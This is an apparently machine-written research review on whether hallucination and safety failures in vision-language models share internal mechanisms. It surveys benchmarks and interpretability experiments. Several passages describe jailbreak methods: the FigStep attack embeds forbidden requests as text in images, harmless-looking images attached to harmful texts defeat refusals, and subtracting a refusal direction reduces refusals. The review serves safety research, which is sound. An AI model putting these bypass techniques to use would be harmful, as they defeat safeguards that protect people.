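# Do hallucination and safety failures in vision-language models share a mechanism?

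## What are the two failures, and what would count as a shared mechanism?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Researchers have studied two failures of these models at length, mostly separately. In a hallucination, the model states something about an image that the image does not support, for example that a woman is sitting on a bench when there is no bench. In a safety failure, the model gives a harmful answer to a request that it was trained to refuse, and that it often does refuse when the same request comes as plain text. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes hallucination as mainly a reliability problem, in contrast to attacks by someone who wants the harmful answer. *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two failures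 have one underlying mechanism. That claim can mean several different things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a language model takes in an image.

### From image to answer

Most open vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open model with the simplest form of this arrangement. Its vision encoder is CLIP, a network already trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP divides the image X into a grid of patches and returns Z = g(X), which contains a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for each patch. The projector, which in LLaVA is a single matrix W, converts each feature vector into a vector of the size that the language model uses for words, giving H = W · Z. The vectors in H are the image tokens. The language model receives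 them alongside the tokens of the user's request and processes both in the same way. LLaVA-1.5, a successor used in many experiments, replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). It turns an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 image tokens (*Visual Funnel*, 2025), while a short question may take up only ten or twenty tokens.

The language model is a stack of layers. Each layer holds one vector per position in the input, the hidden state, and updates it. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. For position i, the layer calculates a score s(i,j) for each position j up to and including i, and converts the scores into weights:

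A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i,k))

Position i then receives a weighted sum of information from the other positions. The weights add up to one, so a larger weight on some tokens means a smaller weight on the rest. Each layer runs many such calculations side by side, and each of them is an attention head. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

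p(answer | image, request) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | image, request, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Every factor is conditioned on the image, but the formula doesn't require the image to have much effect on any of them. A word that fits the preceding words well can get a high probability whatever the image shows.

LLaVA's training is one place where both failures could begin. Liu and colleagues first trained the projector on 595,000 image-caption pairs, with the encoder and language model fixed. They then trained the projector and language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. Two text-only OpenAI models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, wrote those examples from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images. The language model starts with everything it learned from text, including any training to refuse, and the second stage then changes its weights.

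In newer models, the image can enter the language model at more than one place, which affects experiments. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the projector merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one image token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes DeepStack, a design that sends features from intermediate layers of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model, so the image enters at four places rather than one.

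### Measuring hallucination

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, the oldest of the common measures. CHAIR compares the objects in a caption with human annotations of the photograph, for 80 kinds of object. For example, one model described a photograph as showing a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is wrong, so the caption's score per object, CHAIRi, is 1/3. The score per caption, CHAIRs, is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, which is 1 for this single caption.

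CHAIR depends heavily on how much the model writes. Li, Du and colleagues asked LLaVA first for a short caption and then for a brief description in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). The captions became about 40% longer, and the share with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Recent work usually fixes the prompt's wording and the maximum output length. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for instance, asks for a detailed description and sets a limit of 512 tokens. Even so, anything that makes a model say less can lower CHAIR without helping the model perceive the image more accurately.

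Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a steadier alternative. A POPE item is a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Each of 500 photographs has six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often accompany those in the picture. The main metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). F1 alone can mislead, because a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of one half and a recall of one, which gives an F1 of about 67%. LLaVA, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, came close to this, answering "yes" to between 95% and 99% of the questions. Any POPE score should therefore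 appear with the rate of "yes" answers.

A gain of a point or two on the original POPE is also weak evidence about a mechanism, because the benchmark has labelling errors and is now easy for many models. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled its images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. With corrected labels, the model with the best average F1 fell from first to tenth of seventeen. Many models now get more than 90% right on both kinds of question. *DASH* (2025) offers a harder set, built from images that lack the object asked about and had already misled several models.

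HallusionBench, by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), pairs an image with an edited copy. One question is whether two orange circles are the same size. The original image is a well-known optical illusion in which the circles are equal but look unequal. In the edited copy, the right-hand circle really is larger. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, answered "yes" for both images. The benchmark's strictest metric, question-pair accuracy, counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every image paired with it. GPT-4V scored 31.4%, and LLaVA-1.5 scored 9.5%, below the 15.6% for random guessing.

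Guan and colleagues also sort the errors. If a model answers correctly for the original image but repeats that answer for the edited copy, they attribute the error to "language hallucination", meaning that stored knowledge has overridden the image. They call misreadings of the image "visual illusion". The rule is reasonable but not conclusive, since a model that failed to register the difference in size would also answer "yes" twice.

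### Three safety failures, and over-refusal

Safety failures in vision-language models come in three forms, which differ in where the harm is. In the harmful-text form, the user writes an openly harmful request and attaches an image, which may be irrelevant. In the harmful-image form, the text is innocuous and the image carries the harm, either as a scene or as written instructions. The FigStep attack, for example, puts the forbidden request into the image as text. In the harmful-combination form, the text and image are each harmless alone but harmful together. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), which introduced the SIUO benchmark of such cases, gives the example of a view down from a rooftop paired with a request to encourage exploring new worlds. Together they suggest that someone is thinking of jumping. Human judges rated only about 53% of GPT-4V's answers on SIUO as safe, and 13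 of the 15 models tested scored below 50%.

Newer benchmarks use much the same division. According to *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), HoliSafe labels the image, the text and the two together as safe (S) or unsafe (U), in that order. The three forms above are therefore SUU, USU and SSU.

The division matters when looking for causes, because an explanation that works for one form may not work for another. A model could refuse a harmful text without using the image, so a failure there cannot come from a failure to use the image. The image must somehow be interfering with a refusal that the text alone would have triggered. When the harm is in the image or in the combination, the refusal depends on what the image shows. An average over all three forms can hide this difference. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) reports an average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful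 answer) of 47% when the text carried the harm and 32% when the image did, so the harmful-text form is not a minor one.

A model can bring its attack success rate to zero by refusing everything, so SIUO also scores whether answers are useful, and other tests measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *SafeRI* (2026) uses two of these tests, XSTest and MSSBench. XSTest has 250 safe text prompts and, for contrast, 200 unsafe ones. MSSBench has 1,960 request-image pairs, half showing a safe situation and half an unsafe one.

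*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why both kinds of error need counting. The study used 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one image and red in the other. Models had to say whether a request like "Can I cross now?" was safe. Google's Gemma-3-12B judged 15 of the unsafe images safe, while another open model, InternVL3-8B, judged 39 of them safe. But Gemma also judged 22 of the safe images unsafe, compared with 8 for InternVL3. Gemma missed fewer hazards partly because it is readier to refuse overall. It is also somewhat better at telling the cases apart, judging both images correctly in 23 pairs, compared with 15 for InternVL3.

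For hallucination, the counterpart to refusal is abstention, where a model declines to answer because the picture does not show enough. This differs from refusing because of harm, even when the wording is similar.

### The proposed causes

A *language prior* is what the model expects from text alone. In a clear example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a caption described a plate of food with broccoli "and a fork", but the image contained no fork. A model that predicted objects from the image alone proposed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a model that predicted the next word from only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. A language prior would cause a safety failure if the model gave an ordinary-sounding request the usual helpful reply, even though the picture made that reply dangerous.

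*Visual grounding* is how much an output depends on what the image shows. It can be weak because the encoder loses a small object, the projector maps its features badly, or the information reaches the language model but doesn't affect the answer. Weak grounding and strong priors are hard to separate in practice. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe models as filling the gaps from their priors when visual detail is lost. The two causes still call for different remedies, since a sharper image should help a model with poor grounding but do little for one whose prior overrides even a clear image.

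*Attention dilution* is the drop in attention to the tokens that matter as other tokens are added. It happens because attention weights add up to one, and its size depends on the attention scores. When the input has hundreds of image tokens, the few that show the relevant object could get very little weight, and so could the few words that make a request harmful.

### Intervening on a model

Behaviour alone will rarely distinguish these causes, as the orange circles show, so researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on its output. They commonly use four techniques.

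Ablation removes or silences a component, such as an attention head, a set of tokens or a direction in the hidden states. To ablate a direction, one subtracts from each hidden state its part along that direction. If a behaviour disappears, it depended on the component, but if nothing changes, the conclusion is less certain because another component may be doing the same job. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in the original DeepStack model. The model's accuracy on questions about object attributes was 79.5% with all image inputs intact, and it never fell below 76.1% when either the image tokens at the input or the features that enter in later layers were silenced.

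Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues ran a model on both images of a pair, copied the hidden states at chosen positions in one layer from the safe run into the unsafe run, and let the later layers continue from there. Their measure is the normalized recovery:

R = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

P is the probability that the model calls the situation safe. If P is 0.9 for the green light, 0.1 for the red light and 0.5 after patching, then R is 0.5, which means the copied states carry about half of the difference between the verdicts. The two inputs should be as alike as possible. When the same researchers added random noise to the image tokens instead of using an edited image, the verdict flipped in only 28 of 66 cases. One could study hallucination in the same way, with a photograph that contains a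 chair and a copy with the chair removed.

Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, zeroes the attention from one group of positions to another over several successive layers. For example, blocking attention from the text to the image tokens shows in which layers information from the image reaches the text. Activation steering adds a vector to the hidden states during generation. This vector is usually the difference between the model's average hidden states on two sets of inputs. When those sets are requests the model refused and requests it answered, the vector is called the refusal direction, and adding or subtracting it makes refusals more or less common.

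These techniques can show more than a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts something, such as whether a request is harmful, from the hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the answer depends on it.

Experiments need extra care when a model receives the image at several points. Du and colleagues gave some of these points a photograph containing a red object and others a copy in which the object was blue. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, recolouring only the image tokens at the input changed 65% to 74% of the answers about that object, and recolouring only the later features changed none. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring the input tokens changed 5% of the answers, and recolouring the later features changed 63%. An experimenter who edited only the input tokens of the DeepStack model could easily conclude that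 it hardly uses images.

### What "shared mechanism" could mean

In the strongest sense, a shared mechanism means that the same internal components, such as attention heads or a direction in the hidden states, produce both hallucination and safety failures. Silencing or repairing those components should then change both failures, and a stronger intervention should change both more.

A weaker reading is that one upstream cause produces both failures through different components. Suppose the encoder blurs small details. The model may then name an object that is not there and, through separate later steps, overlook a warning label. Restoring the detail should reduce both failures. Silencing a later component, such as one that produces refusals, should affect safety but not hallucination.

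The two failures might instead be linked through training. In the POPE paper, Li and colleagues found that the ten most common objects in MSCOCO, the photograph collection behind much of the instruction data, made up 42% to 55% of the objects that four models hallucinated in an average image. If the same data also taught the models to answer every question about an image helpfully, both failures would have a common origin. Retraining on different data should then change both, but an intervention on the trained model could still change only one. The frequency figures do not establish this, because objects that are common in MSCOCO tend to be common in ordinary text too, so the language model may have been biased toward them before it was trained on images.

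Finally, the failures may merely correlate across models. A developer with more money and better data may produce a model that hallucinates less and also refuses harmful requests more reliably. That correlation gives no reason to expect that changing one failure in a given model will change the other.

The most informative result against shared components would be a double dissociation, in which silencing one set of heads reduces hallucination without changing the attack success rate, and silencing another set changes the attack success rate without changing hallucination. Each failure would then depend on something the other does not need. Finding only one of these effects would be much less convincing, because the unchanged failure might just be harder to shift, or its benchmark less sensitive. Even a full double dissociation would not rule out a common upstream cause or a common origin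 in training.

An effect on both failures also needs checking. Removing any fifty attention heads damages a model, and a damaged model may name fewer objects and also write fewer usable instructions for causing harm. The right comparison is with removing fifty random heads or, for steering, adding a random vector of the same length. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues made a similar comparison for image tokens, patching the tokens of the edited region and also three random sets of the same size from elsewhere in the image.

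They also tested the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" in the output, and this control may be the more important one for comparing the two failures. A wrong "yes" is a hallucination in POPE, and in their safety test it declares a dangerous situation safe. Any intervention that makes the model say "no" more often will therefore reduce both kinds of error, and will look like evidence of a shared mechanism unless someone also counts the correct "yes" answers it removes.

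## How far do language priors and weak visual grounding explain hallucination?

Models often hallucinate objects that would suit the scene. In *Who Brings the Frisbee*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a photograph of a boy in a green field, for which the model InstructBLIP mentioned a frisbee that wasn't there. They also counted which correctly named objects most often accompanied hallucinated ones, using AMBER, a benchmark with human annotations of what each picture contains. For InstructBLIP, the top five were mostly words that describe a setting: "tree" (60 cases), "water" (52), "sky", "beach" and "road".

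The pattern fits a language prior, since frisbees and fields appear together in text, but it fits a visual association equally well. The model may have learned from captioned photographs that this kind of grass comes with frisbees, in which case the image would be causing the error. Huang and colleagues caution that the counts alone don't establish a cause.

### Correcting for the prior

Two methods from 2023–24 tried to reduce such errors while the model writes, without retraining it. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model twice at each step, once with the real image and once with a distorted copy, and scores every candidate token as follows:

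score = (1 + a) × logit with the image − a × logit with the distorted image

The formula takes the ordinary logit and adds the difference that the clear image makes, multiplied by a, which sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that a is 1, the boy in the field is holding a ball, and the model is choosing between "frisbee" and "ball". With the real image, "frisbee" has a logit of 2.0 and "ball" 1.8, so the model would write "frisbee". With the distorted image, the logits are 2.4 and 1.0. The corrected logits are therefore 2 × 2.0 − 2.4 = 1.6 for "frisbee" and 2 × 1.8 − 1.0 = 2.6 for "ball", so the model would write "ball". If these were the only candidates, the probability of "ball" would rise from 45% to 73%.

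Subtraction could also promote an absurd token that had a very low logit with the distorted image. VCD guards against this by considering only tokens that were already likely with the original image, as Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*. Even when VCD corrects an error, that doesn't prove the error came from text alone. A distorted photograph may still show a green field, so VCD would also penalize the word "frisbee" if the model had inferred it from the field.

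OPERA, the other method, uses the model's attention. In a long caption, later tokens sometimes attend heavily to a few earlier tokens that act as a summary of the text so far, and the model may continue from that summary with little new information from the image. OPERA uses beam search, which tracks several possible continuations at once, and lowers the score of any continuation with this attention pattern. If the pattern persists, OPERA goes back to the summary token and tries a different continuation.

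Later tests of both methods have been mixed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, ran them on three older models. With LLaVA-1.5, 58.3% of captions contained a hallucinated object under ordinary sampling and 56.2% under plain beam search, compared with 51.6% for VCD and 50.5% for OPERA. With InstructBLIP, the rates were 57.7% for VCD and 55.0% for OPERA, both worse than ordinary sampling (51.0%) and beam search (42.0%). On POPE's questions about common objects, InstructBLIP with OPERA answered "yes" most of the time, so it recognized 97% of the objects that were present, but only 59% of its "yes" answers were right.

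Results for newer models are no clearer. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested VCD and OPERA on questions with a false premise, which assume something that the image contradicts. VCD clearly reduced hallucination in only two of five models. In InternVL3-8B the rate fell from 69.0% to 60.7%, but in Qwen3-VL-8B it rose from 30.5% to 33.0%. VCD should have done better on these questions, because the premise is present in both of its runs. The subtraction should therefore weaken the premise's influence and strengthen the image's. OPERA reduced hallucination in three models but slightly increased it in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, where it also lowered accuracy by 13 to 15 points on the same questions without the false premise.

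Many variants of VCD followed, some of which contrast different instructions or attention patterns instead of images. VCD itself raised accuracy on HallusionBench by only about one point when Lu and colleagues tried it on three models trained to reason at length before answering. This small gain is only weak evidence against language priors as a cause, because the output for a distorted image may be a poor estimate of what the model would predict from text alone. It does suggest that subtracting that output is not a general remedy.

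### Do hallucinated words depend less on the image?

A similar contrast can serve as a measurement. Zhao and colleagues calculated a contrastive grounding score for each token w that a model wrote:

Δ(w) = log P(w | image, text so far) − log P(w | blank image features, text so far)

The second run replaces the image features with zeros. If a word has a probability of 0.3 with the image and 0.1 without it, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means the image did not change the word's probability. If hallucinated words came purely from language priors, their scores should be around zero or below.

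Zhao and colleagues matched 9,397 words from captions of 100 photographs to object annotations and found 115 hallucinations. The mean score for the image's influence was 0.185 for hallucinated words and 0.211 for the rest, so on average the image made even the hallucinated words more likely. This would be expected if a green field led the model to mention a frisbee that wasn't there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot show whether the image's influence was correct.

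The grounding score is a weak detector of hallucinated words. The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated word has a lower score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. On these photographs, the grounding score's AUROC was 0.574. When Zhao and colleagues split the words at the median score, the AUROC was 0.612 in the upper half and 0.538 in the lower half.

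On a smaller set of 50 photographs, the grounding score reached an AUROC of 0.588. Zhao and colleagues present this as better than two general measures of uncertainty, entropy (0.380) and the probability of the top token (0.401). But a measure with an AUROC below 0.5 is still informative, because one can reverse its predictions. Entropy would then score 0.620, higher than the grounding score.

The comparison may also understate the difference between real and hallucinated objects. At about 94 words per caption, the 9,282 "grounded" words must be nearly everything the model wrote, including words like "the" and "and" that depend little on any image. Comparing hallucinated objects with correctly named ones would be a fairer test.

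Zhao and colleagues also found that the score falls as a caption gets longer. Over 30 photographs, LLaVA-1.5's average dropped from 0.39 in the first half of the caption to 0.07 in the second, and another model, Shikra, dropped from 1.13 to 0.41. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the models relying more on language priors. That may be right, but the score would fall even if a model used the image as much as before, because both runs receive the text so far. Once a caption has mentioned a stove and a sink, the model can infer that the scene is a kitchen even without the image.

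The same team built a decoding method, SAFE, that penalizes tokens with low grounding scores. With LLaVA-1.5, 53.0% of captions contained a hallucinated object under SAFE, compared with 56.2% under beam search. SAFE also produced shorter captions, and when Zhao and colleagues divided the rate by caption length, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.60% and 0.62% per word.

### Attention heads that follow a false premise

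Stronger evidence for the influence of text comes from changing a model's internal activity. Jiang and colleagues did this with path patching, a form of activation patching, in five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: LLaVA, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. They ran each model on the same photograph with two questions, one with a false premise and one neutral. For each pair they knew the answer that the premise suggested and the correct answer, and they measured the model's preference between them:

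L = log p(answer suggested by the premise) − log p(correct answer)

They then copied the output of one attention head from the neutral run into the false-premise run and measured L again. If L falls from 1.5 to 1.2, for example, the head's importance is 0.3, meaning its original output had pushed the model towards the false premise. Jiang and colleagues call this a hallucination-driving head. If L rises, the original output had pushed the model away from the false premise, and they call it a hallucination-resisting head. They averaged the importance scores over 256 examples.

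The two groups were unequal in all five models. Summed over all heads, the driving effects were on average 1.51 times as large as the resisting ones. The driving effects were also more spread out, with the top five driving heads accounting for 14.0% of their group's total effect, compared with 27.2% for the top five resisting heads. This seems to mean that many heads each pass on a little of the premise, while a few have strong resisting effects.

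Jiang and colleagues checked these roles by silencing heads while the models answered 500 other questions. Silencing driving heads reduced hallucination in all five models, silencing resisting heads increased it, and silencing the same number of random heads changed little. With driving heads silenced, the share of answers that followed the premise fell from 44.4% to 22.4% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 30.5% to 25.9% in Qwen3-VL. They had chosen the heads using questions about objects, but silencing the driving heads also reduced hallucination when the premise was about an attribute or a relation. These reductions ranged from 3 points for relations in Qwen3-VL to 32 points for attributes in LLaVA-NeXT.

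Silencing heads might also make a model follow the premise less because it damages the model. To limit the damage, Jiang and colleagues trained a detector that uses the resisting heads to recognize a conflict, and silenced the driving heads only when it found one. Qwen3-VL's hallucination rate fell to 26.4%, and its accuracy on the neutral questions stayed within a tenth of a point of the original. InternVL3's rate fell much further, from 69.0% to 46.8%, but its accuracy on neutral questions fell by almost 5 points. LLaVA's accuracy on them fell by more than 6 points. The drop in Qwen3-VL's hallucination rate is smaller than InternVL3's, but damage is less likely to explain it.

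This is good causal evidence that text can override an image through identifiable heads, but it explains only part of the problem. Between 50% and 85% of the hallucinations remained after the driving heads were silenced, depending on the model. The experiment also could not detect failures of visual grounding, because the image was the same in both runs and only the wording changed. A head that fails to pick up a small object would fail in both runs and get no score. A false premise also differs from the ordinary expectation that a fork goes with a plate of food, a distinction Jiang and colleagues make themselves. Their driving heads may play no part when a model adds a fork to a caption unprompted.

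### A grounding pathway and a hallucination pathway

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, kept the question fixed and changed the image. They studied five models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on POPE's hardest questions, which ask about absent objects that often accompany those in the picture. They ran each model normally, then added enough random noise to the image tokens to bring its accuracy down to chance. Finally, they restored one component at a time to its normal activity. A component here is either the attention step of a layer or its feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. The effect of a component is:

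effect = Δ(restored) − Δ(noisy), where Δ = logit of the correct answer − logit of the wrong answer

Liu and colleagues compared these effects between questions the model answered correctly and questions where it hallucinated. They assigned components with a clearly larger effect on the correct answers to a "visual grounding pathway" and those with a clearly larger effect on the hallucinated answers to a "hallucination pathway". Each model had between 26 and 48 such components. The grounding components were mostly in the middle and late layers, while the hallucination components were more common in early layers and near the two ends of the network.

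To test the hallucination pathway, they multiplied the outputs of its components by 0.25 or 0.5. In LLaVA, they weakened only the ten strongest of the pathway's 30 components, because weakening all 30 lowered accuracy by 9 points. False "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by no more than 2 points. Weakening the same number of random components did not help in any of the three models where they tried it. When they disabled the grounding pathway, accuracy fell to chance in all five models.

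Accuracy fell only slightly, but the share of present objects that each model still recognized changed more. The last column of the table gives this share, which can be calculated from the accuracy and the false "yes" rate because POPE asks equally often about present and absent objects.

| Model | False "yes" answers | Accuracy | Present objects recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 84.8% → 78.4% |
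| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 82.0% → 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 88.0% → 73.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 92.4% → 78.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 91.5% → 84.5% |

In every model, the share of present objects recognized fell by at least as many percentage points as the share of false "yes" answers did. The models mostly became more likely to answer "no", without getting much better at telling present objects from absent ones.

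Liu and colleagues saw this trade-off in a comparison method. They trained a linear probe on each attention head to tell hallucinated from correct answers, then steered the head's activity along the probe's direction. With InternVL3-8B, the strongest setting reduced false "yes" answers to 6% on the questions used for tuning, but recall, the share of present objects recognized, fell from 0.92 to 0.73 on the test questions. Their selection procedure excluded this setting, which they describe as an over-correction towards "no". But the setting they chose for weakening the hallucination pathway also reduced the same model's recall, to about 0.78.

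This may be because they found the pathways by sorting answers to questions about absent objects, where every correct answer is "no" and every hallucination is "yes". A component that simply favours "yes" would then look like part of a hallucination pathway.

Some of their results don't fit such a simple account. When they weakened the same components on AMBER, false "yes" answers about relations between objects fell by more than a third in three models, but false "yes" answers about attributes hardly changed in three of the five. A general shift towards "no" should have reduced both. Silencing the grounding pathway made four of the five models answer "no" to everything, but it should have produced more "yes" answers if the pathway only favoured "no". The grounding pathway therefore seems to carry information about the image, while the role of the hallucination pathway is less clear.

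Liu and colleagues found that, on questions where a model had hallucinated, restoring a component of the grounding pathway usually pushed the answer towards the hallucination. They take this to mean that the visual evidence was present, but that the components which normally carry it had come to carry the answer favoured by the prior. A simpler explanation is that restoring part of a normal run tends to bring back that run's answer, which on these questions was wrong. The result would look the same if the model had misread the image, so it doesn't distinguish a strong prior from weak grounding.

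Hallucination did not look like a single direction in the hidden states here. This matters for any comparison with refusal, which researchers often model as a single direction. Within the components of the hallucination pathway, the leading direction captured only 45% to 69% of the variation that set hallucinated answers apart. Steering along one direction per attention head reduced false "yes" answers by 4.1 points on average, compared with 7.4 points for weakening whole components.

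It is unclear whether the hallucination pathway overlaps with Jiang and colleagues' driving heads. The driving heads were mostly in the middle and late layers, whereas much of the hallucination pathway was in the early layers. The studies also used different questions, and one examined single heads while the other examined whole layer steps. Both included Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, so silencing the driving heads in these models and running them on POPE could test for overlap directly.

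### Do newer models still trust text over images?

Researchers have often described vision-language models as text-dominant, meaning that they follow the text when it disagrees with the image. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ten models that accept text, images and audio, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the 1,000 test items combined a short sentence, a picture and a sound from three different categories. For example, the sentence might say that a bird is squawking while the picture shows a vehicle. The model chose which of three labels best described the item, and each label matched only one input.

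Eight of the ten models chose the label that matched the picture for more than half of the items. Gemini 3 Flash did so for 82% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 72%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the label that matched the text for only 7%. The two exceptions, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the text label for 52%. When Yan and colleagues removed the sound, leaving only a sentence and a picture, all ten models favoured the picture.

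Text dominance is therefore out of date as a general description of models in spring 2026. Text can still cause hallucinations, though. Qwen3-VL-8B, released in 2025, accepted a false premise about an object in 30.5% of Jiang and colleagues' questions, and a false premise about a relation in 58.8%. How the text is presented probably matters. Yan and colleagues presented the sentence and the picture as two descriptions of the same thing and asked a neutral question, whereas a false premise is part of the user's question. Yan and colleagues' test also leaves out unstated expectations, such as the fork beside the plate, because these give the model no sentence to reject.

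A model that usually favours images might still favour text when it hallucinates. To test this, Yan and colleagues trained a linear probe on the conflicting items to predict which input a model would follow, then applied it to POPE questions in three of the models. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probe gave a much higher probability of following the text when the model hallucinated than when it answered correctly. It detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.96 in that model, 0.99 in MiniCPM-o 2.6 and 0.87 in Qwen3-Omni.

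These figures are far higher than those for Zhao and colleagues' grounding score, but the task was easier. Yan and colleagues used only questions where the correct answer was "no", so every hallucination was a "yes". They shuffled the order of the two options, so the probe could not simply detect the letter of the answer, but it could still have detected that the model was about to say "yes". A probe on the first layer did no better than chance, but this does not rule out that possibility, because the model has not yet formed an answer there. Yan and colleagues did not test an intervention, so their result shows that hallucination and a tilt towards text occur together, but not which one causes the other.

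### Sorting errors by cause

Another approach is to read the wrong answers and judge what went wrong in each, as Lu and colleagues did for 200 hallucinations from models that write out their reasoning before answering. They attributed about 16% to perception, where the model misses the visual evidence, and 20% to reasoning, where its conclusion departs from evidence it had already registered. They found both problems in about 10%. The remaining share is 54% if these are three separate groups, or 74% if the 10% is already included in the other two figures. Either way, the count does not support a claim that perception and reasoning account for most hallucinations.

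An example from Lu and colleagues shows how difficult it is to sort errors by type. An image contained the text of a speech urging Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to tear down a wall, and the model was asked whether the text was addressed to Gorbachev. Ronald Reagan addressed the real speech to Gorbachev. The model read the name Brezhnev correctly but answered "yes". Lu and colleagues class this as a reasoning error set off by the name in the question, but a language prior could equally have overridden what the model had read.

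The other example was a map of the 2020 US presidential election on which Texas was blue. The model described Texas as red and concluded that the Republicans had won the state. Lu and colleagues classify this as a perception error. But the Republicans did win Texas in 2020, so a model relying on what it had learned from text would also have said red, and we can't tell from the written answer which explanation is right. One test would be to use a map whose results the model is unlikely to know, such as a map of an invented country. If the model still named the wrong colour, stored knowledge of the result could not be the reason.

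Lu and colleagues also tried strengthening different groups of heads by multiplying their outputs by a factor somewhat above one. Their "perception heads" are early heads that gave the image more than a set share of their attention (22% to 30%, depending on the model). Their "reasoning heads" are later heads that attended almost entirely to text. In Ocean-R1, strengthening the perception heads slightly lowered accuracy on HallusionBench, from 49.4% to 48.2%, while strengthening the reasoning heads raised it to 54.4%. In R1-Onevision, both changes helped, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 60.7% for the perception heads and 59.4% for the reasoning heads. Both models descend from Qwen2.5-VL, so the balance between the two kinds of error may depend on later training as well as on the original model. Ocean-R1's result also doesn't fit a simple contrast between image and text, since the heads that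 helped it on a visual benchmark attended least to the image.

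## Why does adding an image change whether a model refuses a harmful text?

Attaching an image to a plainly harmful text can stop a model from refusing it. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, measured this with VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious requests paired with harmless pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests when it received only the text, 56.9% when a blank image was attached, and 61.5% when the original pictures were attached.

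From the harmful text alone, the model would predict a refusal. If this language prior outweighed the image, the model would still refuse, so the prior doesn't explain the failure in any simple way. Researchers disagree about how the image interferes with the refusal.

### Two accounts of the missing refusal

One explanation is that the image stops the model from recognizing harm. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell safe from unsafe requests using the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate for text-only requests but about 65% accurate for requests with images. A probe trained on text-only requests classified about 70% of unsafe requests with images as safe. They concluded that images move the hidden states towards the "safe" side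 of the probe's boundary.

Their requests, however, were not plainly harmful texts. A typical one asked how to make "this product" alongside a picture of a bomb, which the text-only version replaced with a caption. The probes may have done badly because the model could not interpret the picture, which is a different failure from ignoring a harmful text. A probe trained on text may also give meaningless outputs when an image moves the hidden states outside the range covered by its training data.

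Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the first of these objections in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, and add that pictures convey abstract harms such as fraud or privacy violations poorly. They therefore used requests whose text stays openly harmful, such as one for instructions on hacking into personal devices. They defend the other account, that the model recognizes the harm and still fails to refuse.

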